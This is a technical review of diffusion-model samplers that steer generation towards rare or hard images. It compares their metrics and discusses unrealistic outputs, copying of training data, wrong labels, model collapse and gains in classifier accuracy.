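Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, get rid of the discriminator. They take a pretrained generator and a pretrained classifier for noisy pictures, and they use the classifier twice:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z - a\,\Sigma\,\nabla^{*}_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t) + b\,\Sigma\,\nabla^{*}_{\hat{x}_0}\log p(y\mid \hat{x}_0).$$

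The term with $a$ lowers the classifier's confidence that the noisy picture belongs to class $y$, while the term with $b$ raises its confidence that the estimated finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ belongs to that class.

How far can one turn up $a$ before the label stops meaning anything? Without normalisation, the push away from the class steers the sampler towards a density proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)^{-a}$. Bayes' rule says that $p(x\mid y)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, so the target is

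$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1-a}.$$

At $a=0.5$ the label has half its usual weight. At $a=1$ it has none, and the sampler produces pictures of any class. Above 1 the sampler avoids the labelled class. This calculation assumes that the classifier and the generator agree, and it is only approximate for a sampler that works in steps, but it shows that $a$ can't rise far before the label loses its effect. Singh and colleagues used unnormalised gradients with $a$ between 1 and 5 for their pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The generator's own label input and the term with $b$, whose strength they raised as high as 100, must have kept those pictures in their class to the extent that they stayed there.

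It is less clear that the term with $b$ keeps pictures realistic. It rewards pictures that are easy to classify, and a picture can be easy to classify without looking like a real photograph. Late in the process, the noisy picture and the estimate are almost identical, so the two gradients are nearly the same. With equal strengths they should nearly cancel, so most of the steering should happen in the early and middle steps.

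On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, with $a=b=0.5$, the reported FID is much better than that of hardness guidance, and recall is slightly lower. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the average and spread of generated pictures' features with those of real ones, and lower is better. Recall is the share of real pictures that have generated ones nearby. Neither measures rarity, and a sampler that produced mostly rare pictures should get a worse FID against ordinary photographs, because it no longer imitates their distribution. The better FID could therefore mean more realistic pictures or a weaker shift towards the sparse regions. A hardness score or neighbour distance for the same samples would have helped to tell which. At the larger size, the evidence consists of two pictures each of a tench, a sulphur butterfly and an electric guitar.

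The method does not need the 1.2 million pictures or a trained discriminator, but each step still needs two gradients from the classifier.

### Guidance without class labels

Hardness guidance and its 2026 variant both need to know the class of every picture. Minority guidance, the sampler from *Don't Play Favorites*, does not. It begins by computing the minority score of the training pictures, which is cheap because a single draw of noise per picture is enough. A classifier then learns to predict the level $l$ of that score, from common to unusual, when it sees only a noisy version of the picture. During sampling the guidance term is

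$$g(x_t,t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\psi}(l\mid x_t),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the classifier's weights. The gradient has its usual sign here: it pushes towards a category, and the category happens to be "unusual". Setting $l$ to a different level gives more or less unusual pictures.

The sampler needs the extra classifier because it has only noisy pictures, and the minority score is defined for clean ones. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) reports that training this classifier for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels takes 40 days on a V100, an older Nvidia processor. Training also requires many real pictures, which somebody working with a small medical dataset may not have. Other researchers retrain the generator itself to cover rare cases better, but their methods need labels that mark which examples are rare.

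### Why not push the likelihood down?

A diffusion model already contains an estimate of how the density changes around any noisy picture, so it may seem odd to train a classifier at all. The gradient of the log-density, often called the score function, is just a rescaled version of the noise prediction $\hat{n}$:

$$s(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = -\frac{\hat{n}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}} .$$

Pushing a sample along $-s(x_t)$ moves it towards lower density, but it also puts back some of the noise that the step was supposed to remove, because $-s(x_t)$ points in the direction of the predicted noise. The least likely noisy pictures are mostly those with too much noise, and very few of them would become an unusual dog when denoised. Um and Ye reject this kind of guidance for that reason.

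Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, use it anyway, mainly for designing drug molecules, and add a correction. Their guidance has the form

$$g(x_t,t) = -\lambda_t\,s(x_t) + \rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0),$$

where $r$ is a network's prediction of how useful the finished molecule will be, and $\lambda_t$ and $\rho_t$ are strengths. The term with $\lambda_t$ flattens the density by changing $p$ to $p^{1-\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, a region that was 100 times as dense as another becomes only 10 times as dense.

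The correction adjusts the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, which averages over many possible finished molecules and may not be a sensible molecule itself. The sampler works on a batch of several hundred molecules. It moves their estimates towards finished molecules that are plausible under the generator, keeps the estimates from bunching together, and then adds noise again to return to the current step.

Nguyen and colleagues counted "novel hits", meaning generated molecules that differ from the training set, look drug-like, seem easy to make and have a better predicted fit to a target protein than the median known active molecule. For the protein Jak2, 9.2% of molecules were novel hits with the full method, compared with 8.3% without the low-density term and none without the correction. Results for three other proteins were similar, with small gains from the low-density term, one of them well within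 the variation between runs. The correction, which keeps samples plausible, therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the low-density term added a little. The correction increased running time by 85% for molecules. They also tested the sampler on images, but with the low-density term switched off, so those tests don't show how well the method generates rare images.

### Self-guided sampling

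Um and Ye found another way to do without the extra classifier. Their sampler computes a minority score for the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ instead of for a finished picture. At a given step it estimates the finished picture, mixes fresh noise into the estimate up to a chosen level $s$, and denoises the result to get a new estimate $\hat{x}_0'$. The measure is the average distance between the two:

$$\tilde{M}_s(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(\hat{x}_0,\ \hat{x}_0')\,\big].$$

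Unusual features, such as glasses on a face, tend to vanish in the second round of denoising, which makes the distance between the two estimates large. The sampler uses the gradient of this distance with respect to $x_t$ as guidance, which strengthens the features that the generator would otherwise smooth away. Um and Ye treat one of the two estimates as fixed when computing the gradient.

The method needs only the pretrained generator, with no labels, real images or extra training. Sampling takes more computation, because each guided step runs the network again and computes a gradient through it. Um and Ye reduce the extra computation by guiding only once every few steps, for instance one step in five, which they say still works well.

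They prove that if $d$ is the squared difference between pixels, then a weighted sum of the measure over all noise levels equals, up to a constant factor, a standard bound on the negative log-likelihood of $\hat{x}_0$ under the generator. They offer this as a reason to trust the measure, but lowering an image's likelihood under the generator should also favour clutter and fine texture. In practice the method does not have to use squared pixel differences or sum over every noise level, which may limit this effect. Um and Ye point out that the ImageNet pictures with the highest values have complicated visual content, which they regard as typical of rare examples, though a measure of detail alone would also give such pictures high values.

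### Changing the prompt or the starting point

Two later samplers change something other than the picture in progress. The same two researchers published one of them, MinorityPrompt, in 2025 for text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. It optimises the prompt to steer the picture towards low-density regions. In comparisons by Park and Um, its pictures had more complex textures and patterns than ordinary samples.

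Boost-and-Skip, also from 2025, changes how sampling begins to encourage rare features, then runs the generator without guidance. Because it has no gradients to compute, it adds very little computation, according to Park and Um, and so requires the least of any sampler designed for rare pictures.

### Borrowing another network's idea of rarity

These samplers all define rarity by the generator or its training data. Park and Um's JEPA guidance uses DINOv2 instead and lowers the JEPA-SCORE of the estimated finished picture. Doing this directly would be far too slow, because the sampler would repeatedly have to compute all the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian. That matrix has a column for every pixel value, nearly 200,000 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

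Park and Um use a standard shortcut, randomised singular value decomposition. It finds a small matrix $Q$ that captures the directions in which the Jacobian stretches most, and computes only the $k$ largest singular values. The guidance is then

$$g(x_t,t) = -\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma_i\big(Q^{\top}J_{\phi}(\hat{x}_0)\big),$$

with $Q$ held fixed while the gradient is computed, which saves a good deal of memory.

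Dropping most of the singular values is harmless if the dropped ones are the same for every picture, since a constant has no gradient. Across 1,000 celebrity photographs, the nine largest values accounted for 78.7% of the variation, and the small ones hardly varied. But the sampler keeps only three for faces and for ImageNet. On the half-finished pictures that the sampler works with, Park and Um attribute just 28% of the truncation error to the constant part when two values are kept, and 32% when four are. So the sampler follows a fairly rough version of the score, though it still lowers the full score.

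Park and Um leave the first fifth of the process unguided, because early estimates are too blurry for DINOv2, and then apply the push at every third step. On a text-to-image model, guiding from the beginning cut ImageReward, an automatic rating of how well pictures suit their prompts, from 0.23 to 0.11 and made the pictures no more atypical. The delay also helps keep the picture consistent with its prompt or class label. DINOv2 doesn't take either as input, but much of the picture's content is already set by the time the push begins.

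### What the samplers score on one measure

Park and Um compared six samplers on two tasks, generating CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels without labels and ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 with class labels. They generated 30,000 pictures with each sampler and averaged their JEPA-SCOREs, where lower means more atypical. They also computed the FID between each set and a reference set of rare pictures, the 10,000 training pictures with the lowest JEPA-SCOREs.

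| Sampler | JEPA-SCORE, CelebA | JEPA-SCORE, ImageNet | FID to rare photographs, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −221.67 | −102.01 | 26.44 |
| Hardness guidance | −138.71 | −71.82 | 42.33 |
| Minority guidance | −145.90 | −118.76 | 34.84 |
| Self-guided sampling | −171.85 | −114.94 | 37.90 |
| Boost-and-Skip | −202.89 | −125.77 | 32.01 |
| JEPA guidance | −300.79 | −241.62 | 18.33 |

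On both tasks, hardness guidance produces samples that are less atypical than those drawn without guidance. The other older samplers do the same on faces. The CelebA figure for hardness guidance deserves little weight, because the method needs classes and CelebA has none. Park and Um substituted a classifier that distinguishes faces from other pictures, which makes it a rather different algorithm.

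JEPA guidance achieves the lowest JEPA-SCORE by a wide margin, but it was built to lower that score, which is measured with the same DINOv2 encoder that steered it. Hardness guidance likewise looks successful when judged by the hardness score. Each sampler is likely to do best on the measure it optimises, but the table shows this only for JEPA guidance, since it doesn't include hardness scores or neighbour distances for the same pictures. FID is not an independent check either, because the reference photographs were chosen by JEPA-SCORE, which gives an advantage to a sampler that aims for low JEPA-SCOREs.

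The table does show that the kinds of rarity are different. Compared with unguided pictures, the ImageNet pictures made with minority guidance, self-guided sampling and Boost-and-Skip were all somewhat more atypical on average, but further from the rare photographs. Park and Um's examples of real ImageNet pictures suggest why. Neighbour distance tends to pick out ordinary objects in odd surroundings, such as an eagle near a construction crane, while JEPA-SCORE more often picks out odd objects or behaviour, such as misshapen lemons and mating eagles. A classifier that relies too much on backgrounds might learn more from pictures like the eagle near the crane.

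A sampler that follows the gradient of a network's score could also change the score a lot while barely changing the picture, as happens with adversarial examples, so a low JEPA-SCORE does not prove that a picture looks unusual. Park and Um provide better evidence from a study in which 31 people saw pairs of pictures that text-to-image models had made from the same prompt and starting noise, and chose the more atypical one. People chose JEPA guidance over unguided sampling 81% of the time, over self-guided sampling 79% and over MinorityPrompt 77%. These percentages are consistent with each person judging ten pairs per comparison, so the number of different pictures may have been small. On quality and match to the prompt, people preferred JEPA guidance to self-guided sampling and MinorityPrompt about two times in three, but slightly preferred unguided sampling to JEPA guidance, by 53% to 47%.

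### What guidance costs per picture

Park and Um also timed five samplers on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, with prompts from COCO. One of them, CADS, was designed to make the results more varied, not to produce rare pictures. It adds noise to the conditioning information and reduces that noise as sampling proceeds.

| Sampler | Seconds per picture | JEPA-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
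| No guidance | 1.45 | −292.27 |
| CADS | 1.44 | −311.23 |
| Self-guided sampling | 7.24 | −311.14 |
| MinorityPrompt | 12.42 | −322.33 |
| JEPA guidance | 10.44 | −355.40 |

CADS matched self-guided sampling in a fifth of the time, though with a slightly lower ImageReward. But on SDXL-Lightning, a faster model that needs only four steps, CADS made pictures more typical than they were without guidance, while self-guided sampling still made them less typical. Anyone who proposes a slow sampler should probably compare it with faster methods like CADS, as Park and Um did.

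JEPA guidance should also be compared with rejection sampling, which generates unguided pictures and discards those that miss the chosen threshold. A guided picture takes 7.2 times as long to generate as an unguided one, so rejection sampling is faster if more than about one unguided picture in seven clears the threshold, ignoring the time needed to score them. Guidance is faster only for rarer targets, and they must be rarer still if some guided pictures miss the threshold or are too distorted to use.

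## Are the generated examples realistic, new and correctly labelled?

ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training photographs per class, so the rarest 1% of a class is about a dozen pictures. A sampler aimed at low-density regions has to produce thousands of pictures like these. The generator can use what it learned from other classes, so training on overturned trucks may improve its pictures of overturned buses. But Sehwag and colleagues warn that in sparse regions a generator's distribution is often a poor approximation of the real one. Guided sampling can therefore produce pictures that are unrealistic, differ only trivially from ordinary ones, copy a training photograph, or don't match their label.

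### Unrealistic pictures

A strong class push ruins pictures partly because spoiling a picture is an easy way to raise its hardness score. A blurred smear lies far from the average spaniel, just as an unusual spaniel does. Sehwag and colleagues generated the same pictures with many combinations of the class push and the realism push. Where a strong class push had ruined a picture, a stronger realism push restored the main features of the object and the background.

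The discriminator that steers generated images toward realism is probably poor at detecting the distortions that guidance causes. It was trained to tell real photographs from unguided synthetic images, few of which come from sparse regions, so its training data contained few examples of these distortions.

Guided samplers drift away from realistic pictures partly because many of them follow an approximate gradient. At a noisy step, many finished pictures are still possible. If $J$ is the score that guidance should raise, exact guidance follows the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J}]$, where the average runs over the possible finished pictures. Many samplers instead follow the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[J]$, which is easier to learn. If two finished pictures are equally likely and score 0 and 4, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{J}]$ is about 3.3 and $\mathbb{E}[J]$ is 2. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold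 Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, prove that the gap between the two gradients can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. They studied movement plans for simulated robots, but pictures also have many dimensions, and samplers that score a single estimate $\hat{x}_0$ make a similar approximation.

Their remedy needs no extra training. At each step it finds the training examples closest to the current estimate, adds the right amount of noise to them, and projects the sample onto the few directions in which these neighbours vary most. This may work less well for rare pictures, because their nearest training examples are few and far away, and the projection could pull the picture back towards ordinary ones.

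How would one know whether the pictures are realistic? The usual measures are precision and recall. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines them with balls in feature space. Around each embedding $\phi$ in a set $\Phi$, draw a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the set, at distance $d_k(\phi)$. The union of the balls is an estimate of the manifold:

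$$\mathcal{M}_k(\Phi)=\bigcup_{\phi\in\Phi}\big\{z:\lVert z-\phi\rVert\le d_k(\phi)\big\}.$$

Precision is the share of generated pictures inside the balls around real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures inside the balls around generated ones.

The balls are largest where examples are sparse, so precision most easily counts a bad picture as realistic in the regions where a generator is most likely to fail. Recall has a similar weakness because it uses balls around the generated pictures. *Rarity Score* (2022) points out that an isolated generated picture can inflate the estimated manifold and make recall look too high. When Singh and colleagues used hardness guidance on small ImageNet pictures, recall was substantially higher than with ordinary sampling, but FID was worse. Some of the rise in recall could come from a few stray generated pictures with very large balls.

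Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticise precision and recall for this sensitivity to outliers. Their replacement for precision, called density, counts how many real pictures' balls contain each generated picture and divides by $k$, so a single stray photograph with a huge ball matters little. Park and Um report both measures, using the real photographs with the lowest JEPA-SCOREs as the reference set:

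| Sampler | Precision, CelebA | Density, CelebA | Precision, ImageNet | Density, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| Hardness guidance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Minority guidance | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Self-guided sampling | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| JEPA guidance | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.15 |

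On ImageNet, guidance barely lowers precision. On faces, precision falls a lot with the older samplers, though the version of hardness guidance tested there was makeshift. Some of those faces may be distorted. Others may be realistic but rare in a way that JEPA-SCORE doesn't measure, which would also place them outside the range of the reference photographs. The density metric can't distinguish the two cases, because a realistic picture in a sparse region also lies inside few of the balls around reference photographs.

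*Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on these metrics, and every metric failed many of the checks. For a training set of rare pictures, it would be safer to show people a random sample and ask which pictures look wrong.

### Trivial changes

A picture can be realistic and score as rare without being useful. Sehwag and colleagues' paired pictures showed that guidance can raise the hardness score by changing the colour, zoom or background, while the spaniel may be as ordinary as before.

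Such changes can have some value, since a new background could help a classifier that fails to recognise a cow beside a clock. But random crops and colour shifts are already routine in training and take almost no time, while a guided picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take most of a minute to generate.

Singh and colleagues noticed that strengthening the guidance that keeps a picture in its class also made the object larger in the frame. Large, central objects are usually easy to recognise, so a strong class term may partly undo the effect of the term that makes pictures harder.

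The changes in Park and Um's text-to-image examples are more useful. JEPA guidance changed who was in the picture, producing elderly women in military dress, men with long hair and African-American baseball players. African-American players are not unusual in real baseball. DINOv2's measure of rarity presumably reflects which photographs people put online, and a classifier trained on similar photographs may well need more of these pictures.

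To test whether the guidance makes only trivial changes, one could crop and recolour ordinary generated pictures until their rarity scores match those of the guided ones, then train a classifier on each set. If the two classifiers did equally well on real rare pictures, the guidance would have added nothing beyond such changes. One could also average the rarity score over several crops and colour shifts of each picture during sampling, which should make trivial changes less effective at raising the score.

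### Copies of training photographs

If the training data contain only a dozen examples of something, a generator may reproduce them. Training a classifier on a copy of a rare photograph helps no more than training it on the original twice, which doesn't require a generator. If the photograph is a medical scan or a private portrait, the copy also leaks private information.

Sehwag and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with guidance and measured the distance in a classifier's feature space from each one to its nearest neighbour among the 1.2 million training photographs. The average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real validation photographs. They concluded that the sampler was not simply reproducing its training data.

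However, some of the pictures could still be copies despite this average distance. If 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures were exact copies, at distance 0, and the rest averaged 0.43, the overall average would still be 0.42. The comparison is also unfair, because hardness guidance pushes pictures away from their neighbours, and a distorted picture would also be far from everything. Real validation photographs of equal rarity would be a better baseline.

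Copies of training images can go unnoticed even in real test sets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set. Most were near-duplicates rather than exact copies.

Sehwag and colleagues also paired guided pictures with training photographs and inspected the 500 closest of the 60 billion pairs. The two images in a pair often shared shape and texture, but the team judged none of the guided pictures to be a copy. This is much better evidence against copying than the average, provided that any copies would be among the closest pairs.

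They may not. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a team that included Sehwag, trained 16 diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures. When they flagged every picture within a small pixel distance of a training image, nearly everything they caught was a plain blue sky or a green landscape. One sky lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many other skies. A genuine copy lay 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. Distances between CLIP embeddings were unreliable as well. So the team switched to a relative distance:

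$$c(x)=\frac{d(x,x_{(1)})}{0.5\cdot\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}d(x,x_{(i)})},$$

where $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(50)}$ are the 50 training images nearest to the generated picture $x$. The sky scores about 2. If the copy's other neighbours are about 0.2 away, it scores about 0.7.

With this measure they found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. This is about one distinct original for every 800 generated pictures, far too few to shift an average. The 500 pairs that Sehwag and colleagues inspected could likewise come mostly from crowded regions, where every image has close neighbours, and a slightly altered copy of an unusual photograph could rank too low to be among them. Ranking the pairs by relative distance would be an easy way to check.

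Generative models sometimes copy rare training photographs, but repetition in the training data clearly matters more than rarity. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 500 times with the caption of each of its 350,000 most duplicated training images and got 109 copies. They then tested outliers, the images furthest from their neighbours. Imagen, a Google text-to-image model, reproduced 3 of its 500 most outlying images, each of which occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most outlying images.

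Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, that diffusion models copy rare examples less readily. They trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules apply much more often than others. Even without duplicates in the training data, the models copied strings made of common parts first and strings with rare parts later. Training sets with more unusual strings delayed copying overall. Models trained on images also copied examples made of common parts first.

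But these findings concern what comes out in ordinary sampling, and a model can retain a picture that ordinary sampling never produces. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, test for this by fixing a noise level $\sigma$ and applying the denoiser repeatedly to its own output, starting from a training picture. If the picture barely changes, the model has retained it at that level. The critical scale $\sigma_c$ is the highest noise level at which this happens. For an ideal denoiser, and a picture that makes up a small share $\theta$ of the data and lies at distance $d$ from its only neighbour,

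$$\sigma_c\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}.$$

Isolation matters much more for retention than repetition. Doubling the distance doubles $\sigma_c$, but going from one copy in 10,000 to two raises it by only about 4%.

The experiment with real networks fits this reasonably well. López Amado and colleagues added foreign pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Coloured handwritten digits were the most out of place. An added picture appeared among 100,000 generated pictures only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of it. Yet the critical scale flagged digits that the training set contained just once. It flagged 88.2% of the digits that never appeared in sampling, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

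Guidance towards low density might make the sampler produce such hidden pictures, because it steers towards the isolated places where they lie. This is a guess, but Sehwag and colleagues warn that their sampler could exploit copying on larger and less carefully curated datasets. Guidance has a similar effect in text-to-image models, where it usually exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains that for a memorized picture, the prediction with the prompt is already close to the training image and the one without it is near the average of the data, so guidance amplifies whatever sets that image apart. Anyone who trains on guided pictures should probably check them for copies by relative distance, even if the generator passed that check without guidance.

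### Wrong labels

A generated picture is usually labelled with the requested class, whether or not it shows that class. Hardness guidance makes a mismatch more likely because it pushes the picture away from the requested class. Sehwag and colleagues treat guided pictures as novel when their neighbours in feature space come from other classes, and they say that the examples they print represent their class correctly. But some of the guided pictures may be ambiguous or show the other class. We can't tell these from novel pictures using the features alone, and the team reports no test in which people named what they saw.

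Selecting for rarity also increases the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of unguided pictures don't match their label, and that 90% of these get a high hardness score because they lie far from the average of the labelled class. Suppose also that 5% of the correctly labelled pictures score as high. Out of 10,000 pictures, 90 wrong ones and 495 right ones would be selected, so 15% of the selection would be mislabelled. Any score that measures distance from the labelled class will have this effect to some degree.

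The obvious way to filter generated pictures is to keep only those whose labels a classifier agrees with. If that is the classifier one wants to improve, the filter discards the pictures it gets wrong, which are the hard examples. A different classifier works better the more its mistakes differ from those of the first. Park and Um used an off-the-shelf classifier to label their generated faces, then trained another network on them to predict 40 facial attributes. Any errors the off-the-shelf classifier made on unusual faces ended up in the training labels.

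People are a better check, but they don't always agree with the intended label or with one another. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) audited a widely used set of synthetic digits, where a shape intended as a 7 may look like a 1 to most people. Labels produced by models did not reflect where people were unsure. On the ambiguous digits, classifiers trained on the spread of people's answers, such as 60% for one digit and 40% for another, had confidence that better matched their accuracy. According to the paper, this result may not hold for natural images, but the procedure would suit an ambiguous picture, such as one halfway between a lobster and a crab.

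The main objection to having people check the pictures is the time it takes. If five people spend ten seconds each on every picture, 50,000 pictures take about 700 hours. A random sample of 500 takes about seven hours and would at least give an estimate of how common wrong labels are.

Another approach avoids the problem by generating only the parts of a picture that need no label. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) does this for networks that assign a class to every pixel. It keeps the difficult part of a real photograph, generates new surroundings, and then restores the exact original values of the pixels it kept. Only those pixels count towards the loss, so the labels are as good as the original ones. The generated pixels just provide context. However, the method can't produce new difficult objects. It can change an object's surroundings, for example by putting a cow beside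 a clock, but it can't change the object itself, for example by turning a bus on its roof.

Mixing in real data may also make label errors less harmful. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) used an off-the-shelf detector to label generated scenes and reports that the right mixture of real and synthetic pictures mitigated the effects of the labels' uneven quality. Some of this is dilution. If 15% of the generated labels are wrong and generated pictures make up a fifth of the training set, these errors affect only 3% of all labels. But they remain concentrated among the rare pictures, where there are few real examples to outweigh them.

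### Training generators on generated pictures

Sehwag and colleagues trained their generator only on real photographs, so its errors stayed within one set of synthetic pictures. Errors can accumulate when developers train a new generator on an older one's output, either deliberately or inadvertently, by collecting training pictures from a web full of synthetic ones. The resulting decline is called model collapse. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Dohmatob and colleagues, link it to a lack of diversity in models' output.

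Rare kinds of picture can disappear even if every generator reproduces the frequencies in its training set perfectly. Suppose that 5 of 50,000 real photographs show an overturned bus, and that each new generator learns only from 50,000 pictures made by the previous one. The expected number of overturned buses stays at 5, but the actual number varies by chance, and once it reaches zero, later generators have no examples to learn from. The chance that overturned buses have disappeared is 0.7% after one round, 21% after five and 42% after ten. Guided sampling could slow the loss while some overturned buses remain, but it can't steer a generator towards something it has never learned.

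Real generators are not perfect, and their errors tend to favour the common. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, models that were just beginning to copy overproduced the most common parts of their training strings. Say that each generator makes a rare kind of picture only $s$ times as often as its training set contains it, and that a share $r$ of every training set consists of the original real data. If the kind makes up a share $f_0$ of the real data and $f_t$ of the training set in round $t$, then

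$$f_{t+1}=r f_0+(1-r)\,s f_t .$$

With $s=0.8$ and no real data, the share falls to 11% of its original value after ten rounds. If half of every training set is real, the share settles at 83% of its original value. In this simple model, keeping the real photographs therefore prevents most of the loss of rare kinds.

Filtering between rounds can remove bad pictures, but it can also worsen the loss of rare ones. If a realism filter passes 95% of ordinary pictures but only 60% of rare ones, because it scores them as less realistic, $s$ falls from 0.8 to about 0.5. With half of the data real, the share settles at 67% instead of 83%. One could set a separate threshold for each level of rarity so that the same proportion passes at every level, but this would let through more bad pictures among the rare ones, where generators make the most mistakes.

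## Does training on generated rare or hard examples improve accuracy on rare and shifted data?

Sehwag and colleagues expected their sampler to make classifiers more robust, but their paper does not report training a classifier on the images it generated. Other researchers have since trained classifiers on generated rare or hard images. Accuracy usually rose on rare classes and also rose on some kinds of shifted data, but several of these gains have explanations other than the rarity of the images.

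### Why a few rare pictures could matter

Rare pictures are rare, so it isn't obvious that failing on them costs much. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that it does, because there are so many kinds of rare picture. He starts from the mixture of large and small subpopulations described earlier, and assumes that a classifier that gets the only training picture of a small subpopulation wrong will do no better on the rest of that subpopulation. Its extra error is then at least

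$$\tau_1 \times k_1,$$

where $k_1$ is the number of subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training set and that the classifier gets wrong, and $\tau_1$ is the average share of all pictures that such a subpopulation accounts for.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures, and the data include 10,000 small subpopulations that each make up one in 50,000 of all pictures, or 20% together. By chance, about 3,700 of these subpopulations (37%) appear exactly once in the training set, and another 3,700 don't appear at all. A classifier that doesn't fit the 3,700 lone examples loses up to 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. One picture isn't enough to distinguish a small subpopulation from an outlier, but with this many small subpopulations, fitting all the lone examples is worthwhile.

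This is a reason to care about rare pictures, but it doesn't show that generated ones help. A generator could help with the 3,700 subpopulations that appear once by producing variations on the single picture, so that the classifier learns more than that exact view. It could help with the other 3,700, which are missing from the data, only if it learned about them somewhere else. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether the generator was trained on the classifier's own data or on a much larger collection.

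### Rare faces

Park and Um tested the first case. Their generator and classifier both learned from CelebA. The classifier, a small network called ResNet-18, predicts 40 attributes of a face, such as whether the person wears a hat. They trained it on the real photographs alone and with added faces generated by four samplers, and averaged three runs of each.

| Added faces | Number | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
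|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| No guidance | 50,000 | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Self-guided sampling | 50,000 | 0.903 | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 50,000 | 0.902 | 0.819 | 0.723 | 0.755 |
| JEPA guidance | 30,000 | 0.902 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.775 |

Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted attributes that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of true attributes that the classifier predicts. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

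The second row serves as a control: adding ordinary generated faces did not improve the classifier. The rare faces therefore seem to have contributed to the gains in the other rows, which don't come simply from having more pictures or from the off-the-shelf classifier that labelled all the generated faces. However, the gains are only about half a percentage point of accuracy, and Park and Um don't report the variation between runs.

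JEPA guidance has the highest F1, but most of its lead may come from a difference in averaging. Its precision of 0.824 and recall of 0.731 give its reported F1 of 0.775 by the standard formula, whereas the reported F1 in each of the other four rows is 0.013 or 0.014 lower than the formula gives. Computing F1 separately for each attribute and then averaging would be expected to give a lower figure, so the JEPA guidance row may follow a different procedure from the rest. If it followed the same one, its F1 would be about 0.76, and its lead over self-guided sampling would shrink from 0.018 to about 0.005. Its accuracy is no higher than that of the other two rare samplers, though it used 20,000 fewer faces.

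Park and Um scored the classifier only on the ordinary CelebA test set. They gave no separate score for unusual faces and did not test the classifier on shifted or attacked pictures. The rise in recall suggests that the classifier finds more of the uncommon attributes, but confirming this would require scores for individual attributes.

### Asking the classifier what it finds hard

The samplers above look for rare pictures, which may not be hard for the classifier. In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) instead use the classifier itself to guide generation. They train a classifier on real pictures, use its output to guide a pretrained text-to-image model, and then train a new classifier from scratch on the real and generated pictures together.

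The guidance term is

$$g(x_t,t)=\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\,C\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_0),\,y\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the first classifier, $\hat{x}_0$ the estimate of the finished picture, $y$ the requested class and $\omega$ the strength of the push. $C$ is a measure of how useful the picture would be for training. They tried three such measures: the classifier's loss, the hardness score of Sehwag and colleagues, and the entropy of the classifier's prediction,

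$$\mathrm{Ent}(x)=-\sum_{j} p_j\log p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely.

Guiding the generator towards high classifier loss favours mislabelled pictures, whereas guiding it towards high entropy favours borderline ones. If the generator is asked for a lobster but produces a crab, and the classifier correctly gives "crab" a probability of 99%, the loss for the label "lobster" is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.06. For a picture that the classifier splits evenly between the two labels, the loss and entropy are both 0.69. Entropy guidance can still go wrong by producing blurred pictures, which are also hard to classify.

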